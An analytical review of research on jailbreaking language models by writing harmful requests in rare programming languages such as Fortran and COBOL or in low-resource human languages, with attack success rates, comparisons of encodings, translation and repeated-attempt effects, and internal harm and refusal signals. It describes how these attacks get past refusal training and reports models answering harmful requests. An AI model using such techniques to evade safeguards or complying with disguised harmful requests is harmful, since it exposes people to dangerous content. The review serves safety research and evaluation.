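# Less Common Programming Languages as Carriers of Jailbreak Prompts

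## Refusal training and the uneven supply of program code

A large language model continues text. It can answer a question or finish a half-written program because its training material contained a great deal of both. The companies that release these models also train them to refuse harmful requests, mostly with examples in ordinary prose. Several groups of researchers have reported that harmful requests get past this training more often when written as program code, and that the choice of programming language affects the result. Refusal may therefore be weakest in languages with little training material of any kind. Fortran, a scientific language from the 1950s, and COBOL, an old business language, are the obvious candidates.

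### How a model learns to answer and to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a short piece of text or code). After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token slightly more probable, and this repeats over trillions of tokens. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) documented this stage in unusual detail for StarCoder2, an open family of code models. They trained the models on 3.3 to 4.3 trillion tokens, using the same material no more than five times. Besides source code, the data included bug discussions, software manuals, some 11 million Stack Overflow questions with their answers, Wikipedia and mathematical papers. Because this mixture contains both programs and prose that explains them, a model trained on it learns to convert one into the other. Lozhkov and colleagues also paired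 programs in eleven languages, including Fortran, with their translations into a common intermediate form that compilers use. They hoped the model would learn what constructs in a rare language mean from similar constructs in a common one.

Pretraining does not teach a model to decline requests. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* that harmful information inevitably enters the training data, so developers add safety training before release. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, in which people collect harmful requests, write a suitable refusal to each, and continue the next-token training on these pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces several answers to one request, people mark the one they prefer, and a second model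 learns to predict their preferences. These predictions then serve as a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more probable. Constitutional AI uses an AI system for much of the marking. The system criticises and compares answers according to a written list of principles.

*CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) lists these methods as the usual ones and observes that they aim mainly at safe prose answers to prose requests. Further training can easily undo the resulting behavior. Yi and colleagues describe an experiment in which training on only 340 harmful examples removed the protection from human feedback.

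Outsiders cannot count how many refusal examples a model saw in Fortran, or in any other programming language. Lozhkov and colleagues complain that the developers of proprietary models, and of most open-weight ones, do not disclose their training data. Outsiders therefore have to judge refusal coverage indirectly, from the amount of public code in a language and the behaviour of models under test.

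### Measuring a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully under a given attack. Suppose researchers rewrite 200 harmful requests as Python programs and a model answers 50 of them harmfully, for an attack success rate of 25%. They then rewrite the same requests in a second language and get 80 harmful answers, or 40%. With 200 requests, chance alone can move either rate by six or seven points in each direction, so the 15-point gap here is probably real, but a four-point gap would be weak evidence of a difference.

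Ren and colleagues tested eight models with a set of 520 requests, which produced too many answers for people to read carefully. Like most researchers in this field, they used a judge model, a language model that rates whether the tested model's answers are harmful. Their judge was GPT-4, and its ratings matched the majority of human raters 95% of the time. In the example above, a 5% disagreement is ten answers, so a judge's count of 50 could correspond to a human count anywhere from 40 to 60. The gap between the two languages remains if the judge errs equally in both, but if it rates Fortran answers less accurately than Python answers, its errors distort the comparison. Ren and colleagues reduced this risk by extracting the answer from the surrounding code before the judge rated it.

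Some studies instead use a harmfulness score, a rating from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Two sets of answers can have the same average score but very different attack success rates. Ten answers that all score 3 average 3, and so do five refusals and five fully compliant answers. If only a 5 counts as a success, the attack success rate is 0% in the first case and 50% in the second.

An attack can also fail because the model doesn't understand the request. Ren and colleagues found that some of the smaller models lost track of the request when its encoding became complicated, so attacks on them succeeded less often even though the models had not become more cautious. The same could easily happen in a programming language that a model reads poorly.

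### How much public code each language has

The supply of code is usually measured using the dataset The Stack v2. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, calls it "the current industry standard". BigCode, a research collaboration led by the companies ServiceNow and Hugging Face, built it from a September 2023 copy of Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code. Lozhkov and colleagues give sizes for 32 popular languages, both after duplicates were removed and after the further filtering that produced the training data for the largest StarCoder2 model. The percentages below are shares of the total for those 32 languages.

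| Language | Without duplicates (GB) | Share | Training data (GB) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 548.00 | 8.5% | 199.68 | 10.4% |
| Python | 233.29 | 3.6% | 191.61 | 10.0% |
| C | 202.05 | 3.1% | 114.92 | 6.0% |
| Go | 54.60 | 0.8% | 25.83 | 1.3% |
| Fortran | 4.66 | 0.07% | 3.61 | 0.2% |
| COBOL | not among the 32 | | not among the 32 | |

The shares without duplicates look low, even for Python, because HTML makes up more than a third of that total. Filtering removes most of the HTML, so the training columns are a better guide to what a model learns from. In those columns, Python outweighs Fortran by about 53 to 1.

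The 0.27 million Fortran files in the table of Lozhkov and colleagues are an undercount. In *A Taxonomy of Programming Languages for Code Generation*, Raihan, Newman and Zampieri (2026) list a matching 271,017 files as "Fortran" and another 352,647 as "Fortran Free Form", the more modern layout of the language. The total is about 620,000, against more than nine million for Go. The COBOL count is 34,905 files, about one for every 1,600 in Python. For *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) separately searched GitHub, the main site for public code, and had 40,829 distinct COBOL files after cleaning, so the order of magnitude seems right.

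Raihan and colleagues also sort 646 languages into four tiers, with Fortran in the "low" tier and COBOL in the lowest, "scarce". These tiers deserve some caution because every token figure in their list equals the number of files multiplied by ten thousand. The ranking therefore reflects file counts and does not account for files being much longer in some languages than in others. Their counts for Python and Java also appear to be swapped relative to those of Lozhkov and colleagues. Although they describe merging seven collections, they do not provide a second, independent measurement of the rarer languages. For Ada, they list 92,104 files, exactly the number that Jones (2024), in *How much public Ada source code is there?*, quotes from The Stack v2 alone.

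The imbalance persists in a newer collection, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, which contains more than 110 terabytes of code in 770 languages. Hugging Face warns that in the filtered training portion, which reflects GitHub as of August 2025, widely used languages such as C, JavaScript and Python remain "heavily overrepresented" relative to niche ones.

### Rare in public, common at work

A less common language here means a programming language with a small share of public code, however widely industry uses it. Fortran has a small share but is still heavily used in scientific computing. On ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer, about 65% of the programs are in Fortran, and they account for about 70% of the machine's running time, according to Brown, Davies and LeClair (2025) in *Programming RISC-V accelerators via Fortran*. Weather and climate models depend on many older Fortran programs,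 as *Evaluating LLMs for Translating Legacy Fortran Atmospheric Physics to GPU-Accelerated JAX* (2026) explains. *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization* (2026) deals with GAMESS, a chemistry package of more than a million lines, most of them in a 1970s style of Fortran. Replacing such programs is expensive, and *Extending the reach of real-space real-time TDDFT* (2026), a paper on the materials-science program Octopus, describes rewriting them in another language as unrealistic.

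Part of the explanation is that the size of a code collection is measured in text, while supercomputer use is measured in hours. One climate model may occupy thousands of processors for months, but it adds only one set of files to a collection once duplicate copies are removed. Meanwhile, students and hobbyists upload enormous numbers of small Python projects.

Secrecy plays the larger role in the shortage of public COBOL code. Dau and colleagues write that the language still underpins critical systems in banking, insurance and government, but that most of the working code is kept inside companies and rarely becomes public. Nobody knows how much there is. In *Quantity of source in a given language* (2024), a post on the blog Shape of Code, the software researcher Derek Jones guesses that there is at least a hundred times as much closed code of all kinds as open code. He adds that old code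 is especially likely to be missing from Software Heritage. The archive collects from version control systems, which programmers use to track changes, but much older code survives only in compressed files on personal web pages and file servers. Jones is less sure that COBOL is still widely used. Job advertisements now seldom mention it, which suggests to him that much of the existing code is no longer in active use.

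Licences reduce the supply further. Lozhkov and colleagues excluded code under commercial licences and under "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. The training data therefore includes only part of the public code, which is itself only part of all code.

### Carrier language, answer language and the thing requested

The carrier language is the programming language in which a request is written, which may differ from the language of the answer. If a user writes a request for a bread recipe as a Fortran program, the carrier language is Fortran, whether the recipe comes back as English prose or as text inside a Fortran or Python program.

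Harmful requests also differ in what they ask for. Some seek prose, such as instructions for making a poison, and others seek software, such as a working virus. If an English sentence asks for a virus in COBOL, its carrier is English rather than a programming language. Such a request tests whether a model will write harmful software, and the outcome depends heavily on whether the model can write COBOL. Dau and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, produced COBOL that compiled (could be turned into a runnable program) in at most 41.8% of tasks and that worked correctly in 16.4%. Most of the open models they tried produced nothing that compiled. If such models rarely produce harmful COBOL, the reason could as easily be inability as refusal. A request for prose with COBOL as its carrier demands less, since the model needs to read COBOL only well enough to extract the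 request and can then answer in English.

The claim under test is that refusal is weaker when a harmful request is carried in a rarer programming language. If so, when the same requests are put to the same model and only the carrier language changes, the attack success rate should rise as the language's share of public code falls. Ren and colleagues make a version of this claim, based partly on a comparison of Python with Go. But Go is hardly a rare language. The StarCoder2 training data contains about seven times as much Python as Go, and about seven times as much Go as Fortran, so a difference between Python and Go doesn't establish what happens in Fortran, let alone in COBOL.

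The size of a code collection indicates how much code in a language a model was trained on, but not necessarily how well refusal training covers that language, which is what the claim is about. If developers wrote hardly any refusal examples in code, Python would be almost as uncovered as Fortran. Refusal in both languages would then depend on how well refusal training in prose carries over to code. Researchers call it mismatched generalisation when a model's abilities carry over to a new kind of input but its refusals do not.

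## Why refusal might weaken in a rare language

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two general reasons why refusal training fails. One is mismatched generalisation, which means that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does. Their main example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 was probably pretrained on enough Base64 to follow instructions written in it, but trained on few or no examples of refusing them. It answered 3% of 32 harmful requests in plain English and 34% of the same requests in Base64.

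A rare programming language could work the same way. A model may learn to read Fortran from a small amount of code, especially if it can already read similar languages well, and its training may include no refusals in Fortran. If so, refusal should weaken as a language becomes rarer, as long as the model can still read it. But other causes could also raise the attack success rate in Fortran, or make it look higher than it is.

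### Rival explanations and their predictions

The other reason Wei and colleagues gave is competing objectives. Developers train one model to continue text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and some inputs force a trade-off among these objectives. Ren and colleagues suspect that code does this because training on programs leaves a model with a tendency to complete unfinished code, which overrides its safety training. That tendency should be strongest in the languages most common in the training data. This would explain why models refuse harmful requests less often in Python than in English, but it gives no reason to expect fewer refusals in Fortran than in Python.

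A simpler possibility is that the code format alone weakens refusal, because refusal training covers Python no better than Fortran. This would still be a kind of mismatched generalisation, but refusal would drop sharply between prose and code rather than gradually from Python to COBOL.

The rise may also come from making more attempts. Someone who tries a request in ten languages has ten chances to get a harmful answer, so they will usually do better than someone who tries once in Python, even if the choice of language makes no difference.

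With one attempt per request, the attack success rate should change as follows:

| Explanation | From prose to Python | From Python to Fortran |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalisation, language by language | rises | rises, if the model can read Fortran |
| Habit of completing code | rises | stays level or falls |
| Code format alone | rises | stays level |
| More attempts | stays level | stays level |

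More than one of these explanations may apply. Ren and colleagues rely on two that imply opposite effects for rare languages. There is less training data for Fortran than for Python, which should weaken refusal of a Fortran prompt. But for the same reason, the prompt looks less like the code a model usually completes, which should strengthen refusal.

### More attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. The same applies to language probing, which means trying one request in several programming languages to find where refusal is weakest. If a request has a 10% chance of success in every language, trying it once in each of ten languages gives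 a 65% chance of at least one success, the same as trying it ten times in Python.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured the effect on Llama 2, an open model from 2023. They sent it 50 undisguised harmful requests. A strict judge model counted no successes when Llama 2 answered each request once, but at least one success for half of the requests when it answered each 100 times.

The formula predicts any particular test poorly because requests differ in how often they succeed. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that some requests succeed on nearly every attempt, while many never succeed in 100. If every request has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts raise the success rate from 10% to 65%. If a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the average is also 10%, but extra attempts add nothing.

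Researchers disagree about how average success grows with repeated attempts on real mixtures of requests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the growth as a power law, which would allow forecasts from a few attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that measured rates do not follow a power law cleanly. When attackers revise their prompts between attempts, the early attempts can produce most of the successes. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), 247 of one such attack's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came on the first step. Without a reliable correction for unequal numbers of attempts, a fair test of language probing has to give Python as many attempts as all the other languages together.

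### Distance from prose, within Python

Ren and colleagues wrote harmful requests as Python programs in three ways. The simplest keeps the request as an intact English sentence inside the program. The other two break it up, so the model must follow the code to recover it, and the most complex does this less directly. The average success rate across eight models rose from 51% to 68% to 78% as the encoding moved further from prose.

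The rarity of the language can't explain this rise, because all the programs were in Python. The number of attempts can't explain it either, because each request got one try per encoding. Refusal seems to weaken gradually as prompts become less like ordinary prose. This is consistent with mismatched generalisation and counts against the idea that code is a single category in which refusal either works or doesn't.

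Translating a program from Python to Fortran may change its distance from prose as well as the rarity of its language, which complicates any comparison between languages. COBOL would make a useful test because its designers gave it a syntax close to English. If distance from prose matters more than rarity, models might refuse more reliably in COBOL than in Python, even though COBOL is far rarer.

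Harder encodings raised success on some models and lowered it on others. From the mildest encoding to the hardest, success rose from 12% to 32% to 81% on GPT-4-1106, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, and from 24% to 36% to 84% on Claude-2. GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 answered about nine requests in ten with the mildest encoding, and both fell to 84% with the hardest. Between the second encoding and the hardest, success fell on five of the eight models, but large gains on Claude-2 and two versions of GPT-4 raised the average.

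### The habit of completing code

To test their idea of a completion habit, Ren and colleagues placed a harmless sorting program before the attack, which made the prompt look more like ordinary training code. For 50 requests in the second encoding, the success rate rose from 32% to 42% on GPT-4-1106 and from 36% to 54% on Claude-2. The success rate stayed at 0% on both models when the sorting program came before plain-English requests.

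These gains amount to five extra requests on one model and nine on the other. Either gain could plausibly be due to chance, though it is less likely that both are. The experiment also doesn't control for length. Adding sorting code makes the prompt longer and the request a smaller part of it, so harmless prose of the same length might have worked equally well. A more informative result is that harmless code in the prompt did not weaken refusal when the request was in plain English.

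Ren and colleagues also compared two ways for the program to tell the model how to recover the request, an English comment and working code. With the second encoding, switching from the comment to the code raised the success rate from 4% to 32% on GPT-4-1106, but only from 34% to 36% on Claude-2. When the instructions were in comments, both models tended to complete a harmless task in place of the harmful one. The difference on GPT-4-1106 could be explained equally well by working code giving the model more to complete or by its containing less English and so being less like prose.

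A model with more training on code should have a stronger habit. CodeLlama-70b, which is Llama-2-70b with further training on code, answered 93% of the requests in the mildest encoding, compared with 40% for Llama-2-70b. But the gap almost disappeared with the second encoding (93% compared with 90%), and further training can weaken refusal for reasons unrelated to any habit.

The most direct evidence that a model's tendency to continue text already begun can override refusal comes from work on prose prompts rather than code. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks that exploit this tendency. They found that some attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one, promote continuation, while others, called safety heads, promote refusal. In Llama-2-7b, the attack succeeded on 16% of one set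 of requests. Amplifying three continuation heads raised this to 64%, and amplifying three safety heads lowered it to 4%. So the two tendencies compete inside that model, but Deng and colleagues did not test whether code engages the same heads.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SpecCloak* that rewriting requests for malicious software in a technical form lowered refusal in five open models far more than deleting the alarming words did. The models' internal states also shifted towards producing code, but the experiments could not establish that this shift made the models comply.

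### The limit set by comprehension

A model has to understand a request before it can comply with it. When Wei and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 requests encoded in Base64, 91% of its replies were neither refusals nor answers to the question, and only 3% were harmful. GPT-4, as noted above, answered 34% of the requests. GPT-3.5 gave fewer harmful answers because it understood the requests less well.

In the tests by Ren and colleagues, the smaller models that lost track of requests often mistook the first word for the whole task. On Llama-2-7b, the attack's success rate fell from 88% with the second encoding to 54% with the hardest. Since the model answered 88% of all requests in the second encoding, it answered at least 88% of those it understood. If it was no more inclined to refuse with the hardest encoding, it understood between 54% of the requests, if it refused none of those, and 61% (0.54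 divided by 0.88).

Most measurements of skill in rare programming languages concern writing code. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) tested four models on a set of difficult tasks. Depending on the model and language, they solved about 59–89% in common languages and 27–84% in "low-resource" ones, a group that includes Lua and R. Scores declined unevenly between these two groups, then collapsed to 0–1% in languages with practically no public code.

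*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) found an equally steep drop in five esoteric languages, which have deliberately strange designs and almost no practical use. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript but no more than 11% in any esoteric language, even with the language's documentation in the prompt. Rarity explains only part of the drop, since these languages are also hard by design. The tests included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

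A model only has to read the language that carries a jailbreak prompt, and models seem to read rare languages better than they write them. *COBOLAssist* (2026) cites a 2024 test of writing COBOL in which a specialist model beat GPT-4 but solved only 10.27% of the tasks. Translation tests separate reading from writing more clearly. The larger COBOL-Coder model, which Dau and colleagues trained on COBOL, correctly translated COBOL into Java 83.9% of the time but Java into COBOL only 34.9% of the time.

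The evidence on Fortran has changed quickly. *Beyond Code Pairs* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported that models translate code less well in areas with little data, such as Fortran. Less than a year later, *ForTress* (2026) described a system built on Claude Opus 5.5 that translated 1,015 of 1,021 Fortran subprograms into Python. Its output matched the original programs' output bit for bit in every test. The system ran each translation and returned any errors to the model for correction, so the model may understand less on a first reading than this result suggests.

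### A toy model

A simple formula for the attack success rate multiplies the share of requests the model understands by the share of those it does not refuse. The numbers below are invented.

| Carrier language | Share understood | Share not refused once understood | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.98 | 0.20 | 19.6% |
| Rare | 0.80 | 0.45 | 36.0% |
| Very obscure | 0.15 | 0.90 | 13.5% |

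Moving from the common language to the rare one more than doubles the unrefused share and reduces comprehension by less than a fifth, so success rises. Moving to the very obscure language doubles the unrefused share again but reduces comprehension by more than four-fifths, so success falls. This drop has to come eventually, because the unrefused share can't exceed 100% while comprehension can fall to zero. Success could therefore peak at moderate rarity. A study that compared only the common language with the very obscure one would find success rates of 19.6% and 13.5%, which might wrongly suggest that rarity protects the model.

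Wei and colleagues' results for GPT-4 fit this pattern. They also tried ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher that GPT-4 read less reliably than Base64. With ROT13, 16% of the replies were harmful, 22% were refusals and 62% were unclear. If the unclear replies reflect misreading, GPT-4 understood 38% of the ROT13 requests and answered 42% of those (5 of 12). By the same measure, it understood all of the Base64 requests and answered 34% (11 of 32). So refusal was apparently no stronger with ROT13, but the attack succeeded only about half as often. The samples are too small to show that refusal was actually weaker. The difference in comprehension is much too large to be due to chance.

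The formula leaves out partial understanding. A model may misread the prompt, and a lax check can count its reply as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues measured a 96% success rate for attacks in rare human languages when they checked only for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when they used a stricter judge model. In many of the supposed successes, the model had only translated the request back into English.

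### Signals of harm inside a model

A model that answers a harmful code prompt may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and complied anyway. Success rates don't separate these cases, so researchers can look for the difference in the model's internal activity. They average this activity over many harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones, which gives a direction that represents harm. The further a new prompt's activity lies along that direction, the stronger the signal of harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that refusal has a different direction. Shifting a model's activity along the harm direction can make it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while shifting it along the refusal direction tends to make the model refuse without changing whether it classes the request as harmful.

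*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Ren and colleagues' code attack on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For ordinary harmful requests, the harm and refusal signals were both strong by the end of the prompt. A jailbreak that asks the model to play a character suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. With the code attack, both signals were about as weak as for harmless prompts. A moderate harm signal appeared once the models were writing their answers, but it stayed weaker than for other jailbreaks.

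The weak harm signal for code suggests that the model hardly detects that the request is harmful, as mismatched generalisation would predict. If a completion habit were overriding caution instead, the harm signal should remain while refusal weakens, much as in the character-playing attack. Rare human languages may differ, judging by the title of *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026).

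The evidence from code is incomplete, however, because Chua and colleagues derived the harm direction from ordinary requests. If a model represented harmful code along some other direction, their method would miss it. They suggest including disguised requests when deriving the directions, which would help test this possibility. They did not compare programming languages.

The researchers also trained both models further on refusals. On Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the success of one prose attack from 47% to 5% and of another from 66% to 4%, but the success of the code attack rose from 35% to 46%. The code attack's success also rose on Qwen-2.5-7B, from 42% to 51%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the increases may be partly noise, but the large improvements against prose attacks clearly did not carry over to code. Another method, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers,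 lowered the code attack's success to 16% on Llama-3.1-8B but only to 40% on Qwen-2.5-7B. How well refusal transfers thus depends on the model and the training method, as well as on what the examples look like.

Jailbreaks may work in different ways, so an explanation that fits one attack written in code may not fit another. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) used 35 attack methods to train and test small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a jailbreak will succeed. The classifiers were at least 70% accurate on methods seen in training, but often did worse than guessing on methods left out of it.

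### Models that read rare languages better

Wei and colleagues warned that larger models could make mismatched generalisation worse, because abilities may spread to new kinds of input faster than refusal does. If comprehension in the toy model improves to 0.99, 0.97 and 0.80 while refusal stays the same, the success rates become 20%, 44% and 72%, and the highest rate shifts to the very obscure language. If refusal also improved, so that the model answered only 2%, 5% and 10% of the requests it understood, the rates would be 2%, 5% and 8%.

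Some measurements support the warning. Chua and colleagues found that the code attack succeeded on 69% of requests to the untreated Llama-3.1-70B, about twice the rate for the 8B model. Ren and colleagues found that Llama-2-70b was also more vulnerable than Llama-2-7b with all three encodings. The gap was widest with the hardest encoding, which the smaller model often misread.

Better comprehension could also help a model refuse. If a model works out what a program asks for and states it in plain English before answering, the request then resembles those it was trained to refuse. With the mildest encoding, which left the English sentence intact, GPT-4-1106 answered 12% of the requests and GPT-3.5 answered 94%. GPT-4-1106 may have had more refusal training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better comprehension.

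The strongest models may now understand nearly all programs written in Fortran. If so, they would understand Python only slightly better, and a difference in jailbreak success between the two languages would mostly reflect refusal, provided the test used equal numbers of attempts and programs equally far from prose. A test on models from 2023 is harder to interpret, because those models could have misread enough Fortran programs to hide weaker refusal in that language.

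## What rare human languages suggest

Rare human languages pose much the same problem as rare programming languages. A model may read Zulu well enough to act on a request even if its refusal training contains little or no Zulu. Since 2023, researchers have translated harmful requests into dozens of languages to see whether models refuse them less often. Their results are only indirect evidence about Fortran and COBOL, because human and programming languages differ in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller.

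### GPT-4 in 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful English requests into twelve languages with Google Translate. Four were low-resource languages, which have little digital text. GPT-4 received each version once, and human annotators sorted its replies into harmful answers, refusals and unclear replies. The last column below leaves out the unclear replies.

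| Language | Resource level | Harmful | Refused | Unclear | Harmful share of clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | high | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Bengali | medium | 13% | 81% | 6% | 14% |
| Scots Gaelic | low | 43% | 45% | 12% | 49% |
| Zulu | low | 53% | 17% | 30% | 76% |
| Hmong | low | 29% | 5% | 67% | 86% |
| Guarani | low | 16% | 18% | 66% | 47% |

The study's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that worked in at least one of the four low-resource languages. The best single language reached 53%. At the rates in the table, at least one of four independent attempts would succeed 84% of the time, so extra attempts are enough to explain the rise from 53% to 79%. They don't explain the gap between resource levels, because four medium-resource languages reached 22% and four high-resource languages 11% when counted the same way.

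Attacks in Hmong and Guarani had lower success rates because GPT-4 often identified the language or translated the request instead of answering it. Refusal was apparently weaker in Hmong than in Zulu, but the attack succeeded only about half as often.

The same version of GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests in Base64, compared with 34% in the earlier test by Wei and colleagues. The two tests used different requests, but Yong and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added protection against this encoding. If so, developers can fix a weakness quickly once they know about it.

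### Plain requests on newer models

Small open models still refuse harmful requests much less often in rare languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* covers 23 languages and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in low-resource languages, so they still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent.

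Refusals may drop abruptly rather than gradually as languages get rarer. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) divided 18 languages into four tiers and tested each language with plain translation and three other alterations of the request. Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused in 75% of the combinations of language and alteration in the second tier, but in only 31% in the third. The paper's attack success rates probably overstate the harm, because they count any coherent reply that isn't a refusal, even if it misses the point of the request.

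On larger commercial models, the difference in harmful answers between high- and low-resource languages can almost disappear. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models on 200 plain requests in ten languages. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 6% of the requests in English and 54% in Bengali. GPT-4o's rate stayed between 3% and 8% in all ten languages, and Claude Sonnet 4's between 1.5% and 6%, with no clear pattern by resource level.

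*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) reached a similar result with Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Single translated requests to seven commercial models rarely produced harmful answers more than 10% of the time, and language did not significantly predict harm (p = 0.089). But the study used only 47 requests, and English had the lowest rate of harmful answers on every model, so there may still be a modest gap between English and the other languages.

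Government AI safety institutes jointly tested two open-weight models in ten languages, with native speakers checking the translations and human raters labelling the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety in the nine other languages stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. Mandarin and Japanese also lagged behind English, so the gap wasn't confined to languages with little data. A judge model disagreed with the human raters on 18.9% of Japanese answers and on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Differences of a few points in studies that rely on a judge model may therefore reflect the judge's errors.

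*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that a multilingual safety gap persists. The size of the gap now seems to depend heavily on the model. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested models that can call outside tools and examined their replies to harmful requests when they called none. Gemma-4-31B gave harmful answers in 1.7% to 24.5% of these cases, most often in Igbo, while Qwen-3.5-27B gave none.

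A low rate of harm can also mean that a model doesn't understand the language. In the same test, the much smaller Qwen-2.5-3B refused in only about a fifth of such replies in Lao and Haitian Creole, and most of the rest were misunderstandings or remarks about the language. This explanation is less plausible for the strongest models. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page lists ability scores of 87.0% to 98.5% in Yoruba and 97.4% to 99.5% in German. If a model handles Yoruba that well and still gives few harmful answers in it, its refusals must largely carry over.

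### Combining translation with another jailbreak

The gradient often reverses when the request also contains another jailbreak. Atil and colleagues tried two such attacks, one of which rewrites the request in formal logic. Averaged over the six models, English was the safest language for plain requests but the least safe for requests rewritten in logic. Telugu was among the least safe for plain requests and the safest with both attacks. Atil and colleagues suggest that models follow the attacks more successfully in their stronger languages because they handle unusual prompts better in them.

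*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) supports this explanation. Translating adversarial prompts into Bengali raised refusal by 28 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 41 points on Qwen2.5-7B. Answers that weren't refusals were also less harmful outside English, scoring 51 and 55 out of 100 on the two models, compared with 73 in English. The models seemed to have trouble following long role-play instructions in other languages, although a limit on answer length may have lowered some scores.

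The reversal isn't universal. On Claude Sonnet 4, the logic attack succeeded more often in Swahili than in English. With the other attack, GPT-4o gave harmful answers in 5% to 82% of cases, depending on the language, and the rates did not consistently rise or fall with the language's resource level.

Classical Chinese has a large body of writing, but its refusal coverage may still be weak. *Obscure but Effective* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the language's vulnerability to safety measures designed for modern languages. The paper's full attack succeeded on all 50 requests on each of six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But in an ablation on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, classical Chinese alone succeeded on only 18% of requests. Adding other jailbreak techniques raised this to 60%, and an automated search for better prompts raised it to 100%. The ablation had no matching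 runs in modern Chinese, so even the 18% can't be confidently attributed to the use of classical Chinese.

### Translation quality and human testers

A poor translation can make an attack fail by garbling the request. To measure this, Marx and Dunaiski used conversations that approach a harmful goal over several messages. They first sent machine translations automatically, then had native speakers correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves. The table gives the share of conversations that produced harmful answers.

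| Language | Automated | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 73% | 88% |
| Afrikaans | 69% | 89% |
| Swahili | 62% | 63% |
| Zulu | 49% | 62% |
| Xhosa | 46% | 58% |

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. The automated conversations in Zulu and Xhosa produced more garbled or irrelevant replies, and languages with better translation scores had higher success rates. But the languages with the worst translations were also the rarest, so the models may simply have been worse at processing them.

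Better translation can't fully explain the gains from human testers, since English gained 15 points without any translation. The testers could adapt each message to the model's last reply, and their skill varied widely, with individual success rates in Zulu ranging from 29% to 79%. The automated averages also appear to cover all seven models, while the human testers used only three and did not test Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant.

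Translation errors are easier to control in programming languages than in human languages. Researchers can run the Python and Fortran versions of a program and check that they produce the same output. A failed attack is then less likely to be due to a faulty translation, although the model may still misinterpret a correct program.

### How far the comparison carries over to code

Human and programming languages both have very unequal amounts of training data, but Fortran isn't as rare as the human languages in which refusal falls most. *Low-Resource Safety Failures* classes a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of web text, and Zulu's share is about 0.001%. Fortran accounts for about 0.2% of the StarCoder2 training data for 32 popular languages. By the same cut-offs, it would be a medium-resource language, a group in which refusal was only nine points lower than in high-resource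 languages. COBOL, which is far rarer, would be low-resource. The comparison is rough because the human-language shares are of web text and the programming-language shares are of code.

Programming languages also have more in common with one another than English has with Zulu. Fortran and Python both use loops, conditions and function calls, and many of their keywords are English words. A model trained on Python can therefore interpret much of a Fortran program. If comprehension carries over from Python but refusal does not, rarity should have a stronger effect than it does in human languages. If refusal carries over equally well, the effect should be weaker.

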